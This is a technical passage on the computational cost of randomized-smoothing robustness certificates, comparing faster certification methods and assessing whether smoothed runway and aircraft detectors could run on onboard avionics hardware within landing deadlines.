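In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture using 100,000 noisy copies on an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. A CIFAR-10 picture took 15 seconds. PREDICT, which returns an answer without a radius, took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture with 100 copies, and it was right on 65% of the pictures and abstained on 12%.

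Faster hardware hasn't necessarily made certification faster, because networks have grown too. In 2026, Lin and colleagues found that ordinary smoothing took 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image with a larger network on an A100 data-centre GPU.

### Using fewer copies on purpose

The simplest way to save time is to accept a smaller radius. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, work out how much smaller. With a normal approximation to the confidence bound, the expected radius is about

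σΦ⁻¹(pA − z√(pA(1 − pA)/n)),

where z is 3.09 for α = 0.001. They conclude that using ten to a hundred times fewer copies commonly reduces the radius by about 20%.

The next table shows whether this holds when the number of copies drops from 100,000 to 1,000. It uses the exact Clopper–Pearson bound and assumes the same observed share of "yes" votes in both cases.

| Share of "yes" votes | Radius, 100,000 copies | Radius, 1,000 copies | Loss |
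|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.24σ | 0.13σ | 47% |
| 0.90 | 1.26σ | 1.11σ | 12% |
| 0.99 | 2.29σ | 1.98σ | 14% |
| 0.999 | 3.00σ | 2.36σ | 21% |
| 1 (unanimous) | 3.81σ | 2.46σ | 35% |

The 20% figure is reasonable when votes are clear but not unanimous. The formula only predicts what more copies would add. The certificate still uses the exact bound, so the guarantee is as strong as before. Using the formula as a certificate would be unsafe because, for 990 "yes" votes out of 1,000, it gives 2.06σ while the exact bound supports only 1.98σ.

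The number of copies can also be chosen separately for each image. In *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) first run 1,000 copies to get a rough range for the vote share. They then use a precomputed table to find the smallest number of copies that keeps the radius within a chosen distance of what 100,000 copies would certify. On ImageNet at σ = 1.00, allowing a loss of 0.05 in radius reduced the average to about 26,000 copies per image and the time for 500 images from 962 minutes to 250. Giving every image 26,000 copies takes just as long but reduces some radii by up to 0.35.

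As printed, the procedure reuses the first 1,000 votes in the final total, although they helped decide how many more to collect. The standard bound assumes that the number of votes is fixed in advance. The error is probably small, and using only fresh copies for the final count would remove it and add at most 1,000 passes. The reduction in computation may also vary a lot between networks. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, the method reduced the time per ImageNet picture only from 123.5 to 109.9 seconds.

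### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

An ordinary confidence bound is not valid if we check the vote after every copy and stop once it is convincing, because each check is another chance of a false result from a lucky run. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) makes early stopping valid by using confidence sequences, which give an interval after every copy. With probability 1 − α, all of these intervals contain the true share.

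One of his two constructions is based on betting:

1. For each possible share p, imagine a gambler with a stake of 1 who bets on the next vote, at odds that would be fair if the true share were p.
2. The gambler divides the money according to the share of "yes" votes so far.
3. If p is the true share, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Once it does reach 1/α, one can rule out p.

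All the imaginary games use the same run of copies. Being able to stop at any time requires relatively few extra copies. For a unanimous vote at ε/σ = 1.44 and α = 10⁻⁵, the betting method needs 189 copies by calculation, compared with 148 when the number is fixed in advance.

On CIFAR-10, Voráček measured the average number of copies needed to decide whether an image can be certified at a given radius. The betting method needed 531 copies for a radius of 0.5 and about 2,100 to 2,200 for radii of 1.25 and 2. An earlier scheme by Horváth and colleagues, which tries 100, 1,000, 10,000 and finally 120,000 copies, needed between 1,976 and 4,623. The usual guarantee holds, but only for a radius chosen beforehand. If the true vote share is very close to the threshold, the test can run almost indefinitely, so a real-time system would have to cap the number of copies and treat undecided frames as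 uncertified.

Voráček also shows that the Clopper–Pearson bound is slightly too cautious, and tightens it by adding a random number to the calculation, which makes the error rate exactly α. At α = 0.001, however, after a unanimous vote, one random draw in a thousand gives a lower bound of 1 and therefore an infinite radius. The long-run error rate is still correct, but such a certificate would be hard to defend to an aviation authority.

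### Sharing work between copies

Noisy copies of one image resemble each other, so running the network from scratch on each one repeats a lot of work. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (Gao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reduces this repetition for deep equilibrium models, an unusual type of network that applies a single layer repeatedly until its output settles. The method starts each copy from the settled output of the previous one, so one to three rounds are enough instead of 14.

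With 10,000 copies, three rounds reduced the time per ImageNet picture from 88.3 to 27.5 seconds and barely changed the certified accuracy. One round took 15.2 seconds, but accuracy without an attack fell from 45% to 40%.

The votes are then no longer independent. If the extra rounds changed nothing, every copy would repeat the first answer, and a unanimous vote would provide no evidence. To correct for this, Gao and colleagues run a random subset of the copies in full. They use the disagreements to calculate an upper bound on the share of "yes" votes that a full run would overturn, and they discard that share.

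This correction also limits the certified radius. If 100 copies run in full all agree with the shortcut, up to 7.3% of the votes could still be wrong, which keeps the radius below 1.45σ. Running all 10,000 in full would raise the limit only to about 2.85σ. Yet the paper lists 11% of ImageNet pictures as certified at 3σ, so the experiments don't seem to have followed the printed formula exactly. Ordinary runway detectors are not equilibrium models, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't apply directly to other kinds of model.

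A second network can also learn to predict the vote counts directly from the image. Lin and colleagues report that one such method, Accelerated Smoothing, takes 6.2 seconds per ImageNet image, after 180 to 190 hours of preparing training data. They note that the method has no formal guarantee. The second network can be wrong about any particular image, and an attacker could search for images where it fails.

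### Proxy certificates

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* accepts a weaker guarantee but states exactly how much weaker. Its proxy certificate needs one noisy copy:

1. In advance, run the full certification on a few hundred unlabelled images.
2. Look at the images that fail, and set a threshold on the network's score that noisy copies of them rarely pass.
3. In use, approve an image if a single noisy copy scores above the threshold.

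The method guarantees that, on average over future images, it will approve at most 5% whose label an attack has changed. It takes 51 passes per image, 50 to choose the label by a vote among noisy copies and one for the certificate. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, it approved 56% of the images at a radius of 0.14 and 29% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 70% and 55% for ordinary smoothing with 2,000 copies.

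The method gets harder to use as the radius grows. To keep the false-approval rate below 5% under attack, the standard version must keep the rate on the calibration images below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − ε/σ). That limit is 2.7% for a radius of 0.14, but only 0.1% at ε/σ = 1.44. Demonstrating a rate that low requires at least about 980 calibration images with no false approvals, and the paper used 200 to 500. A variant avoids this requirement by running 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image.

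For landing, the main difficulty is that the 5% error rate is an average. The errors could fall mostly on one kind of image, such as snow-covered runways, and the frames of a single approach are so alike that many of them could fail together. The paper warns that the rate can exceed 5% for some groups of images. It recommends the method for uses that can tolerate such errors, such as checking large datasets or deciding when to run the full certificate. When the method was used to decide when to run the full certificate, with every rejected image fully certified, it averaged 829 passes per image instead of 2,000.

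### Laplace-bridged smoothing

Lin and colleagues report the largest savings on small computers. Their method, Laplace-bridged smoothing, doesn't run the network on noisy copies at all:

1. Run the network once on the clean image and keep its features, which are the inputs to the last layer. Also calculate how strongly each feature responds to each pixel value.
2. Assume that the features respond linearly to noise. The class scores then follow approximately a Gaussian distribution. Its spread comes from the noise and from uncertainty about the weights of the last layer.
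3. Convert this Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, which describes random sets of probabilities that add up to 1. The conversion formula is called the Laplace bridge.
4. Draw 100,000 sets of class probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution and count how often the leading class comes out on top. This is fast because it doesn't involve the network.
5. Calculate a Clopper–Pearson bound from the count, and put it into the usual radius formula.

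The table gives the seconds per picture, with 100,000 noisy copies for ordinary smoothing.

| Computer | Pictures and network | Ordinary smoothing | Laplace-bridged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 123.5 | 10.8 |
| A100 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 9.8 | 0.7 |
| Jetson Orin Nano | CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 91.8 | 2.8 |
| Jetson Orin Nano | CIFAR-10, SqueezeNet | 33.3 | 1.2 |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | CIFAR-10, SqueezeNet | 690.9 | 1.4 |
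| Raspberry Pi 4 | CIFAR-10, ShuffleNet | 240.2 | 0.9 |

The Jetson Orin Nano is a small computer with a graphics processor, made for robots and similar devices. The 10.8 seconds for ImageNet seem long for a single run of the network, probably because the response calculation in step 1 takes roughly one backward pass for each of the 1,000 classes.

These certificates do not hold for the smoothed classifier. The confidence bound in step 5 covers only the error from drawing finitely many samples from the Dirichlet distribution. It doesn't cover the difference between that distribution and the network's predictions on noisy images, and drawing more samples can't reveal that difference.

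Lin and colleagues prove that the conversion in step 3 is accurate when the class scores vary little. But the proof contains a constant that is unknown for real networks, and the radius doesn't account for the remaining error. The proof also doesn't cover the linear assumption in step 2, which is the weakest part. Linear approximations work for small changes, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a norm of about 28.

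A network might classify any crop within a distance of 1 from the clean one as "runway" with full confidence, and all others as "taxiway". Its output is constant near the clean crop, so Laplace-bridged smoothing estimates that noise has no effect and certifies "runway" with a radius of up to 3.8σ. But almost every noisy copy is far outside that region, so the smoothed classifier outputs "taxiway".

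The paper's results show that real networks trained without noise behave much like this one. At σ = 0.5, ordinary smoothing of such a network gave the correct answer with a proven majority on 8.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures, while Laplace-bridged smoothing reported 85.4%. With 100,000 copies, ordinary smoothing measures the vote share to within about half a percentage point, so it can't have missed many majorities. So the new method certified a majority that did not exist on roughly 77% of the pictures, at a stated failure probability of 0.1%. On ImageNet, the figures were 0.4% for ordinary smoothing and 67.0% for Laplace-bridged smoothing. Lin and colleagues present these gaps as an improvement in certified robustness.

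Training with noise makes standard randomized smoothing work much better, but it slightly lowered the certified accuracy of Laplace-bridged smoothing. This also suggests that the Laplace-bridged method measures the network's confidence near the clean image rather than how often the network predicts each class on noisy copies.

The radius formula depends on a limit to how fast a vote among Gaussian noisy copies can change. The method's own answer is calculated from the network's behaviour at a single image and has no such limit, so an aircraft couldn't avoid the problem by using that answer in place of the vote.

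With ordinary smoothing, ResNet-110 took 0.9 milliseconds per pass on the Jetson, so 2,000 noisy copies would take about 1.8 seconds. Those images had 32×32 pixels, about a thousandth as many as a LARD 2.0 frame.

### From votes to boxes

All the experiments with these faster methods use classifiers. The smoothed detectors described earlier used a fixed number of copies, 2,000 for everyday photographs and 15,000 for Kumar and Goldstein's face detector.

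Confidence sequences should be the easiest to transfer, because a bound on a box edge already relies on counting yes/no answers. The system would first set a limit for each edge, perhaps from a small batch of copies. It would then run fresh copies until it had shown that more than 92.5% of the outputs fall within each limit. The table gives the average number of copies needed for one edge with a scatter of 2 pixels, at α = 10⁻⁵. These averages are for an ideal test that knows the true share of outputs within the limit in advance, so Voráček's methods would need somewhat more copies.

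| Limit, in pixels from the median | Share of outputs within the limit | Copies needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7 | 99% | 245 |
| 3.8 | 97% | 620 |
| 3.1 | 94% | 6,700 |

These numbers are no better than those from a fixed number of copies, where 500 already give an average bound of 3.8 pixels. Early stopping saved so much computation on CIFAR-10 because some pictures are far easier to classify than others. On an approach, consecutive frames are nearly identical and the runway grows predictably, so a fixed number of copies, chosen in advance for each distance, would probably do about as well and take the same time on every frame.

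## Whether the computation fits aboard an aircraft on approach

With a fixed number of noisy copies, the computing time per frame is roughly the number of copies multiplied by the time for one forward pass. Whether that is fast enough depends on how old a bounding box is allowed to be when it reaches the pilot or autopilot, and on how fast the detector runs on a computer that an aircraft can carry.

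### How much delay a landing tolerates

The clearest official figure for acceptable delay is for pilots' displays. An enhanced flight vision system shows a sensor image, often infrared, on a transparent head-up display so that the pilot can continue an approach in poor visibility. The FAA's advisory circular *AC 20 167B* recommends a delay of at most 100 milliseconds. Its recommendations for the simpler enhanced vision systems include at least 15 new images per second. The circular accepts a longer delay if tests show that the lag doesn't mislead or confuse the pilot. A pilot who steers by a late image may correct too late and make the aircraft oscillate.

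There seems to be no official limit on delay for a detector that feeds an autopilot. An autopilot might tolerate a longer delay, because a navigation filter can update an old position with the motion measured since the image was taken, as long as the image has a timestamp. For example, *Hardware- and Vision-in-the-Loop Validation of Deep Monocular Pose Estimation* (2026), a test of camera guidance for drones, evaluated a total delay of about 0.55 seconds as a conservative worst case.

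The detector also has to produce new results often enough. The camera on Daedalean's test aircraft took a 12-megapixel image every 167 milliseconds, but the computer on the 2021 flights could run the runway detector only every 1.4 seconds. The software extrapolated the runway's position in between. On two approaches with deliberately sharp turns, it lost the runway and took a few seconds to find it again. Daedalean expected faster hardware to make such losses highly unlikely.

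The time left before landing also limits the computation. On a basic instrument approach, the pilot decides at a height of 200 feet whether to continue. According to the FAA, an aircraft on a 3° descent is then about 2,816 feet (858 m) from the runway threshold. At the 70 m/s assumed throughout, it reaches the threshold 12.3 seconds later. At 100 feet, where the pilot must again be able to identify the runway, the aircraft is about 280 m from the threshold and will reach it in about four seconds. The approach images of Bougacha and colleagues end at almost the same point.

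### Measured speeds

The most relevant timings come from *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn, 2026), an Airbus study. Its networks find runways, their corners and their edges in real approach images of 1024×1024 pixels. On a Tesla T4, a data-centre graphics card, the smaller network (Nano) takes 27.4 milliseconds per image and the larger (Medium) 81.1.

Two other timings come from Jetson computers, which are small enough for a drone. *Development and Testing for Perception Based Autonomous Landing of a Long-Range QuadPlane* (2025) reports 19.1 milliseconds for a network that detects helipads, on a Jetson Orin Nano. The drone guidance network from the delay test takes 180 milliseconds on a Jetson Orin NX. Both networks use 16-bit numbers, which need less memory and usually less time than the standard 32-bit format.

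The table multiplies these times by the number of copies, which is either 148, the minimum needed to bound a box edge at the settings used so far, or 2,000, the number used for everyday photographs. The distances assume an aircraft speed of 70 m/s.

| Network and computer | One pass | Whole passes in 100 ms | 148 passes | 2,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 10 ms | 10 | 1.5 s (104 m) | 20 s (1.4 km) |
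| Helipads, Jetson Orin Nano | 19.1 ms | 5 | 2.8 s (198 m) | 38 s (2.7 km) |
| Runways (Nano), Tesla T4 | 27.4 ms | 3 | 4.1 s (284 m) | 55 s (3.8 km) |
| Runways (Medium), Tesla T4 | 81.1 ms | 1 | 12 s (840 m) | 162 s (11.4 km) |
| Drone guidance, Jetson Orin NX | 180 ms | 0 | 27 s (1.9 km) | 360 s (25 km) |

None of the measured networks comes close to certifying a frame within 100 milliseconds. The smaller runway network needs 55 seconds with 2,000 noisy copies of the frame. If the certificate is ready just as the aircraft reaches 200 feet, it applies to an image taken 4.7 km out, where a 45 m wide runway covers 8 or 9 pixels, compared with 47 at 200 feet. Even with 148 copies, the certificate for an image taken at 100 feet is ready only as the aircraft crosses the threshold.

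The real times would be longer. The helipad system spends another 8.5 milliseconds preparing each image and 5.1 milliseconds on post-processing, which includes removing duplicate boxes. Preparation can happen once per frame, but a smoothed detector has to remove duplicates for every noisy copy. At 5.1 milliseconds each, 2,000 copies would add about ten seconds. The computer also has to generate 6.3 billion random numbers to add noise to 2,000 copies of a 1024×1024 colour frame.

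### Batches and extra processors

A graphics card can process several images as a batch, which uses more of its circuits at once. Smoothing is well suited to batching because all the noisy copies are available as soon as the camera delivers the frame. Fritsch and colleagues timed one image at a time, so batching would probably improve on their timings. But fitting 148 passes into 100 milliseconds would require a 41-fold speedup, which is unlikely because a single image of a million pixels already provides plenty of parallel work for the card.

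Running several copies of a network at once on one small computer modestly increases the number of results per second. *Hardware- and Vision-in-the-Loop Validation of Deep Monocular Pose Estimation* reports 5.5 results per second with one copy and a target of 8.5 with several copies that start at staggered times. Each result took longer on average with several copies because they competed for the same hardware.

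Separate processors avoid that competition, and noisy copies are easy to divide between them. If each T4 completes three passes in 100 milliseconds, certifying within that time takes 50 cards for 148 copies and 667 cards for 2,000. At an assumed 70 watts per card, those cards would draw 3.5 and 47 kilowatts respectively, and the aircraft would have to remove nearly all of that power as heat. A system with three independent units for redundancy would need three times as much power.

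### Smaller networks and images

A smaller network saves time with less sacrifice. Going from the Medium to the Nano version makes the runway network three times as fast and lowers its AP for runway edges only from 59.1% to 55.7%. Another threefold speedup would cut the time for 148 passes to 1.4 seconds. However, these accuracy figures are for clean images, and a smaller network might lose more accuracy under noise.

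Reducing the number of pixels helps most. The next table assumes that computing time falls in proportion to the pixel count, starting from the Nano network's 27.4 milliseconds. Small images tend to leave a graphics card partly idle, so these times are realistic only if the images are processed in batches.

| Input | One pass | 148 passes | 500 passes | 2,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024×1024 | 27.4 ms | 4.1 s | 13.7 s | 55 s |
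| 512×512 | 6.9 ms | 1.0 s | 3.4 s | 13.7 s |
| 256×256 | 1.7 ms | 0.25 s | 0.86 s | 3.4 s |
| 128×128 | 0.43 ms | 0.06 s | 0.21 s | 0.86 s |

Averaging the whole frame in blocks of 4 by 4 pixels can reduce it to 256×256. For an ideal detector, this leaves the trade-off between certified radius and detection range unchanged. The runway is still about 12 pixels wide in the reduced image at 200 feet, but it is less than two pixels wide at 6,000 m, where a real network would probably miss it.

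The other way is to use the GPS-based crop, which fits into 128×128 pixels at 6,000 m. At shorter distances the crop is larger, but the system can shrink it to the same size. By this calculation, a T4 could process about 390 copies in the 167 milliseconds between frames from a camera that takes six per second, which is more than twice the minimum needed for a bound.

Daedalean's system already has a network for 128×128 crops, which was required to take less than 5 milliseconds per pass. At 5 milliseconds each, 148 copies would take 0.74 seconds and 500 would take 2.5 seconds. The network may well be faster, since the requirement is only an upper limit.

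This crop network also avoids the list of boxes. It outputs six numbers that describe the runway's shape and position in the image, so there are no duplicates to remove and the percentile bounds apply to each number directly. However, it outputs these numbers even when the crop contains no runway. Without a separate yes/no vote on whether a runway is present, a smoothed version could certify the geometry of a runway that isn't there.

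For very small networks, the number of passes hardly matters. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, study a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Its network receives an image of 8×16 grey pixels. One pass takes a few thousand multiplications, so a modern processor could easily run even 2,000 passes. Such a small image is enough because the runway fills most of the view after touchdown, which it does not do during the approach.

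### Certifying only some frames

If certifying every frame takes too long, the system could certify a few and track the runway in between. With 148 full-size copies on a T4, it would produce a certificate every 4.1 seconds. During the 82 seconds from 6,000 m to 280 m, it could therefore certify about 20 of the roughly 490 frames from a six-per-second camera. An ordinary detector on a second processor would have to handle the rest.

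The certificates don't protect those other frames, so an attacker who can alter any frame would attack them instead. The system can limit the damage by predicting where the runway should be, based on the last certified box and the aircraft's measured motion, and rejecting any uncertified box that differs from the prediction by more than a tolerance. An attacker could then move the box only within that tolerance. But the tolerance has to grow with time, because motion sensors drift and any error in the estimated distance makes the predicted size less accurate. Daedalean lost the runway with only 1.4 seconds between detections, which suggests that four seconds would be too long in rough manoeuvres, at least with simple extrapolation.

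### Spreading the copies over several frames

Since consecutive frames look alike, the system might run the detector on six noisy copies of each and combine the results. Twenty-five frames would give 150 outputs in about four seconds, and the system could update the combined result with every new frame.

But the usual certificate requires all the noisy copies to come from the same image, and each frame of an approach is a different image with its own percentiles. Suppose the last of the 25 frames is taken at 200 feet. In the four seconds before it, the runway grows from 35 to 47 pixels wide, and each side edge moves nearly 6 pixels. The median of the combined outputs roughly matches the runway as it looked two seconds earlier, so the box cuts off about 3 pixels on each side. If the aircraft's heading also changes by 1°, the edges shift by another 15 pixels.

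Combining frames does support a guarantee, though not for any single frame. It follows from the limit on how fast a vote can change:

1. Let pᵢ be the share of noisy copies of frame i that put the left edge at or to the left of some column.
2. If an attacker changes every frame by a norm of up to ε, each share can fall to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) − ε/σ) at worst.
3. Plotted against pᵢ, this worst case is a curve that bends upwards. The average of the reduced shares is therefore at least as high as the curve's value at the average of the original shares.
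4. The average share over the 25 frames thus obeys the same limit as the share for a single image, and so do the percentile bounds.

The guarantee is for the median over the whole four seconds, and that median is out of date by the time it is ready. The runway's movement also spreads out the outputs and widens the bounds.

One could correct for the movement by using gyroscopes and the navigation position to shift and scale each box to match the latest frame. The guarantee would still hold because this correction doesn't depend on the pixels. It would not hold for a correction based on Daedalean's tracker, which estimates the camera's motion from image features that an attacker could change.

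Even with a perfect correction, agreement between frames is weak evidence that the box is right, because the errors of Daedalean's crop network stayed correlated for about three seconds. Four seconds of frames are therefore equivalent to only one or two independent measurements.

### Less time for other aircraft

When detecting other aircraft, the deadline depends on the closing speed. In the earlier example of two light aircraft closing at 100 m/s, detection at 590 m leaves 5.9 seconds. If a detector as fast as the Nano runway network uses 148 copies, certification takes 4.1 of those seconds. The aircraft are then about 184 m apart, leaving less than two seconds to avoid a collision.

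Measured speeds for detecting other aircraft are scarce. *Real-Time Sense and Detect of Drones Using Deep Learning and Airborne LiDAR* (2023) timed a network that finds drones in laser scans instead of camera images. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, each pass took 66 milliseconds with 32-bit numbers and 41 with a mix of number formats. At the faster speed, 148 passes would take 6.1 seconds, slightly more than the time available.

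A higher-resolution camera makes the timing worse, because doubling the detection range doubles the time before a collision but requires four times as many pixels. With a 4096×4096 camera, the range in the example rises to about 2,360 m, which leaves 23.6 seconds before a collision, but the 148 passes would take 65 seconds.

The most effective ways to reduce computation for runway detection also work poorly for detecting other aircraft. An airport map doesn't show where another aircraft will appear, and shrinking each side of the frame by a factor of four reduces a 4-by-4-pixel aircraft to a single pixel. If the other aircraft broadcasts its position, the system can crop around it, but a camera is most useful for finding aircraft that don't. Full-frame smoothing for collision avoidance therefore seems infeasible on current onboard computers.

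### Meeting the deadline every time

Engineers have to show that each task on a flight computer finishes in time even in the worst case, including when the hardware is hot and other programs are running, so an average speed isn't enough. For example, the drone guidance network's average time per pass rose from 0.18 to 0.21 seconds when it shared its computer with the flight controller. Over 148 passes, that adds more than four seconds.

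Smoothing with a fixed number of noisy copies has a predictable running time, because it repeats the same calculation a known number of times. Daedalean designed all its components to take constant time and memory, which made the timing checks simpler. Methods that stop early when the result is clear save time on average but not in the worst case. Removing duplicate boxes could also make the running time vary, since noise can create extra boxes and more boxes take longer to compare. The designer would need to cap the number of boxes. The cap would become part of the base detector, so the guarantee would still hold.

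Memory is easier to manage. At 16 bits per value, 2,000 noisy copies of a 1024×1024 colour frame take up 12.6 gigabytes, but the computer can create them in small batches and delete each batch after the detector processes it, keeping only the predicted boxes.

Speeds measured on development hardware may not carry over to an approved computer. Avionics developers commonly follow the standards DO-178C for software and DO-254 for complex hardware. Daedalean's test system was not meant to meet either. It used a commercial graphics processor, which might be difficult to certify, and the company expected final products would likely use a programmable or custom-built chip instead.

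Moving a network to such a chip often changes its arithmetic, for example from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. A formal proof about the original network might then no longer apply. Smoothing avoids this problem if the aircraft computes its certificates in flight, because the noisy copies run through the converted network.

### Random noise and repeatable results

Aviation engineers expect a system to give the same output each time they test it with the same input. A smoothed detector draws new noise each time, so its boxes vary slightly. In the earlier example with 100 copies, the median position of an edge had a standard error of about a quarter of a pixel.

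The usual solution is a pseudorandom generator, which produces a long series of random-looking numbers from a short starting value, the seed. Anyone with the image and the seed can reproduce the noise and, if the arithmetic is also repeatable, the exact output. But if the aircraft always uses the same seed, an attacker who learns it can search for a change to the image that fools the detector on those noisy copies, which would make the failure probability unreliable.

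A system can satisfy both needs by drawing a fresh, secret seed for each frame and recording it. At 32 bytes per seed and six frames per second, an approach adds about 16 kilobytes to the flight record. The noise generator would also need testing, because noise with the wrong spread or with patterns could make the certified radius too large without any visible fault.

Redundant units complicate this slightly. Paul and colleagues describe a system with three cameras, on the nose and both wings, and three separate networks. The flight management system combines the networks' outputs. Any comparison of these outputs must already allow for small differences because the cameras view the runway from different positions, and independent noise in each unit would add little to those differences.

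### When a certificate is missing

When a smoothed detector can't certify a frame, its median box may still be usable. On an unaltered image, that box is as accurate as it would be with a certificate. Without the certificate, though, the system has no assurance that an attack didn't move the box. Discarding every uncertified box would cause many unnecessary interruptions, because a single missed detection among 148 copies is enough to prevent certification.

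Other checks can help with uncertified frames. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* describes a check that rejects detected points if they don't fit the known shape of the runway. The check needs no noisy copies. It can catch an attack that moves one corner, but not one that moves all the corners to where they would appear from a different aircraft position.

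The right response also depends on height. At 6,000 m, the system can try again on the next frame. A sensible rule might be to break off the approach at 200 feet if there is no recent certificate and no other source of guidance. The pilot also has to know when guidance is missing, and Daedalean's safety analysis treats an unannounced loss as a separate failure. On two test approaches, Daedalean's system had trouble choosing between parallel runways, detected that its estimates were too uncertain, and gave no guidance.

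Close to the ground, giving no output can be as dangerous as giving a wrong one. In the hypothetical system, a filter blocks images that look too different from the training data, so the network produces nothing for them. Paul and colleagues classify the loss of data from all three units as catastrophic, the same class as misleading data from them, even when a human can override the autopilot. They assume the system belongs to aviation's most demanding development level.

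Three units protect much less well against missing certificates than against broken hardware, because haze or a faded runway affects all three cameras at once. If each unit failed to certify 8% of frames, all three could fail together on close to 8%, compared with 0.05% if their failures were independent. Because the scene changes slowly, the failures could also last for many frames in a row.

An attacker can deliberately make the system abstain. If the aircraft had to break off its approach whenever it lacked a certificate, the attacker could keep it from landing while it burned fuel. The backup therefore has to be something that doesn't depend on the same images, such as a radio-based landing system or, in good visibility, a pilot who can land by eye.

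## Certifying on the ground, and guarantees that need one pass

Computation on the ground has no real-time deadline, so engineers could record or simulate thousands of approaches, run the full smoothing procedure on the frames and use the results as test evidence. They would also know the runway's true position in each frame, so they could count the boxes that are both certified and correct. Sorting the results by distance, airport or lighting would show where certification starts to fail.

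Such a test does not by itself provide a guarantee in flight, because the aircraft may run a different detector from the one tested and will see different frames.

### The detector in the test and the detector in the air

If the aircraft runs the base detector without smoothing to save time, the certificates no longer apply, because the ground test never runs that detector on images within the certified distance of the clean frame. The noisy copies it tests are about 443 away from the clean frame, while the certificate covers changes of up to 0.36. A base detector could fail on every image within a distance of 1 and still get a perfect certificate once smoothed. Ordinary detectors do fail at such short distances. The standard SSD that Lébé and colleagues attacked lost most of its AP on LARD well before the change reached a norm of 1.0.

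Liu and colleagues instead test the base detector directly, using 37,000 random changes per object, each of which alters every pixel value by at most one or two grey levels. If the check succeeds, it shows with 98% confidence that at least 98% of such changes leave the object detected. That is useful evidence about sensor noise, but an attacker would search for the changes that make the detector miss the object.

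### From test frames to new frames

Suppose the smoothed detector returns a correct, certified box on 800 of 1,000 test frames. If the frames are a random sample, we can say with 95% confidence that it would do the same on at least 78% of all frames of that kind. But on a particular approach, the current frame could be one where it fails to do so. Finding out would require running the detector on the 2,000 noisy copies, which the aircraft has no time to do.

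The calculation also assumes that frames are independent, but frames from the same airport are not. For LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues took 30 random views of every runway from each image source and reserved about half of their 260 airports for testing. If certification depends mainly on the airport, for example because the concrete is pale or a taxiway runs close by, the roughly 52,000 test images would count as only about 130 observations. Even if all 130 airports passed, we could only be 95% confident that at least 97.7% of similar airports would pass. This result would not cover bad weather or airports with poor satellite images, because the dataset excludes both.

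A rate of 2% is far too high for a failure that could cause an accident. Showing that fewer than one approach in a million fails takes about three million independent approaches with no failures. Certifying one frame from each would take about 46,000 GPU-hours with the smaller Airbus runway network on a T4. A data centre could supply that computing time, but three million independent approaches would be much harder to find.

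### Flying ten noisy copies

The aircraft can close the first gap by running the smoothed detector in flight on fewer noisy copies of each image. Chiang and colleagues already use one routine to return only the median box and another to calculate the bounds. Processing ten copies takes 0.27 seconds with the same network and graphics card.

On an unaltered frame, the median of ten noisy copies is quite accurate. If noise scatters an edge with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, the median has a standard error of 0.74 pixels. Whatever the distribution, the median falls outside the true 7.5th to 92.5th percentile range on fewer than one frame in a thousand.

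Under attack, the certificate is much less reliable for a median of ten copies, because it only guarantees that the true median stays within the bounds. The worst permitted attack moves the true median to a bound, and the ten-copy median then falls outside that bound about half the time. The box can also disappear. If the base detector finds the runway on 95% of noisy copies, an attack at ε/σ = 1.44 can lower that to 58%. The true median still gives a box, but 42% of the time at least five of the ten copies miss the runway, which is enough to lose the box.

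The ground test can allow for this by certifying the ten-copy detector itself, with wider bounds:

1. The median of ten outputs (the midpoint of the fifth and sixth) can pass a limit only if at least five of the ten outputs do.
2. If each output has at most a 15% chance of passing the limit, five or more pass it at most 1% of the time.
3. To keep 85% of the outputs within the limit after an attack, 99.3% must be within it on the clean frame. The upper bound is therefore the 99.3rd percentile instead of the 92.5th.

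The table repeats this calculation with other numbers of copies, for the 40-by-20-pixel box whose edges scatter by 2 pixels. It assumes the ground test uses enough copies to measure the percentiles accurately.

| Copies in flight | Standard error without attack | Limit that holds 99% of the time under attack | Worst-case IoU within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 pixels | 7.5 pixels | 0.15 |
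| 10 | 0.74 pixels | 5.0 pixels | 0.38 |
| 30 | 0.45 pixels | 4.0 pixels | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.25 pixels | 3.5 pixels | 0.54 |
| No limit | 0 | 2.9 pixels | 0.61 |

A box has eight such limits, so the chance that the worst attack breaks at least one is at most 8%. To keep the chance of losing the box to 1%, the base detector has to find the runway on 99.3% of noisy copies of the clean frame.

Ten copies may be a reasonable compromise for a system that tracks the runway over many frames. With fresh noise in every frame, the random errors partly cancel, but an attacker can push the box in the same direction every time. That steady push is more dangerous than the random errors, and the ground test limits it. The main drawback is that the aircraft then relies on a detector that works on heavily noised images and finds distant runways later than an ordinary detector would.

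### The cost on the ground

Running 2,000 copies of each of the 52,000 images in the LARD 2.0 test set takes 104 million forward passes. The smaller Airbus network takes 27.4 milliseconds per pass on a T4, so it would need about 790 GPU-hours, or about four days on eight cards. The larger network would need about 2,340 GPU-hours.

Newer or more fully used hardware would be faster. Liu and colleagues report 469 seconds for a million samples with a medium-sized YOLO at 640×640 pixels, on a server with eight V100 GPUs. If all eight were in use, each pass took 3.75 milliseconds of GPU time. Scaling up to 1024×1024 gives 9.6 milliseconds per pass and about 280 GPU-hours for the test set.

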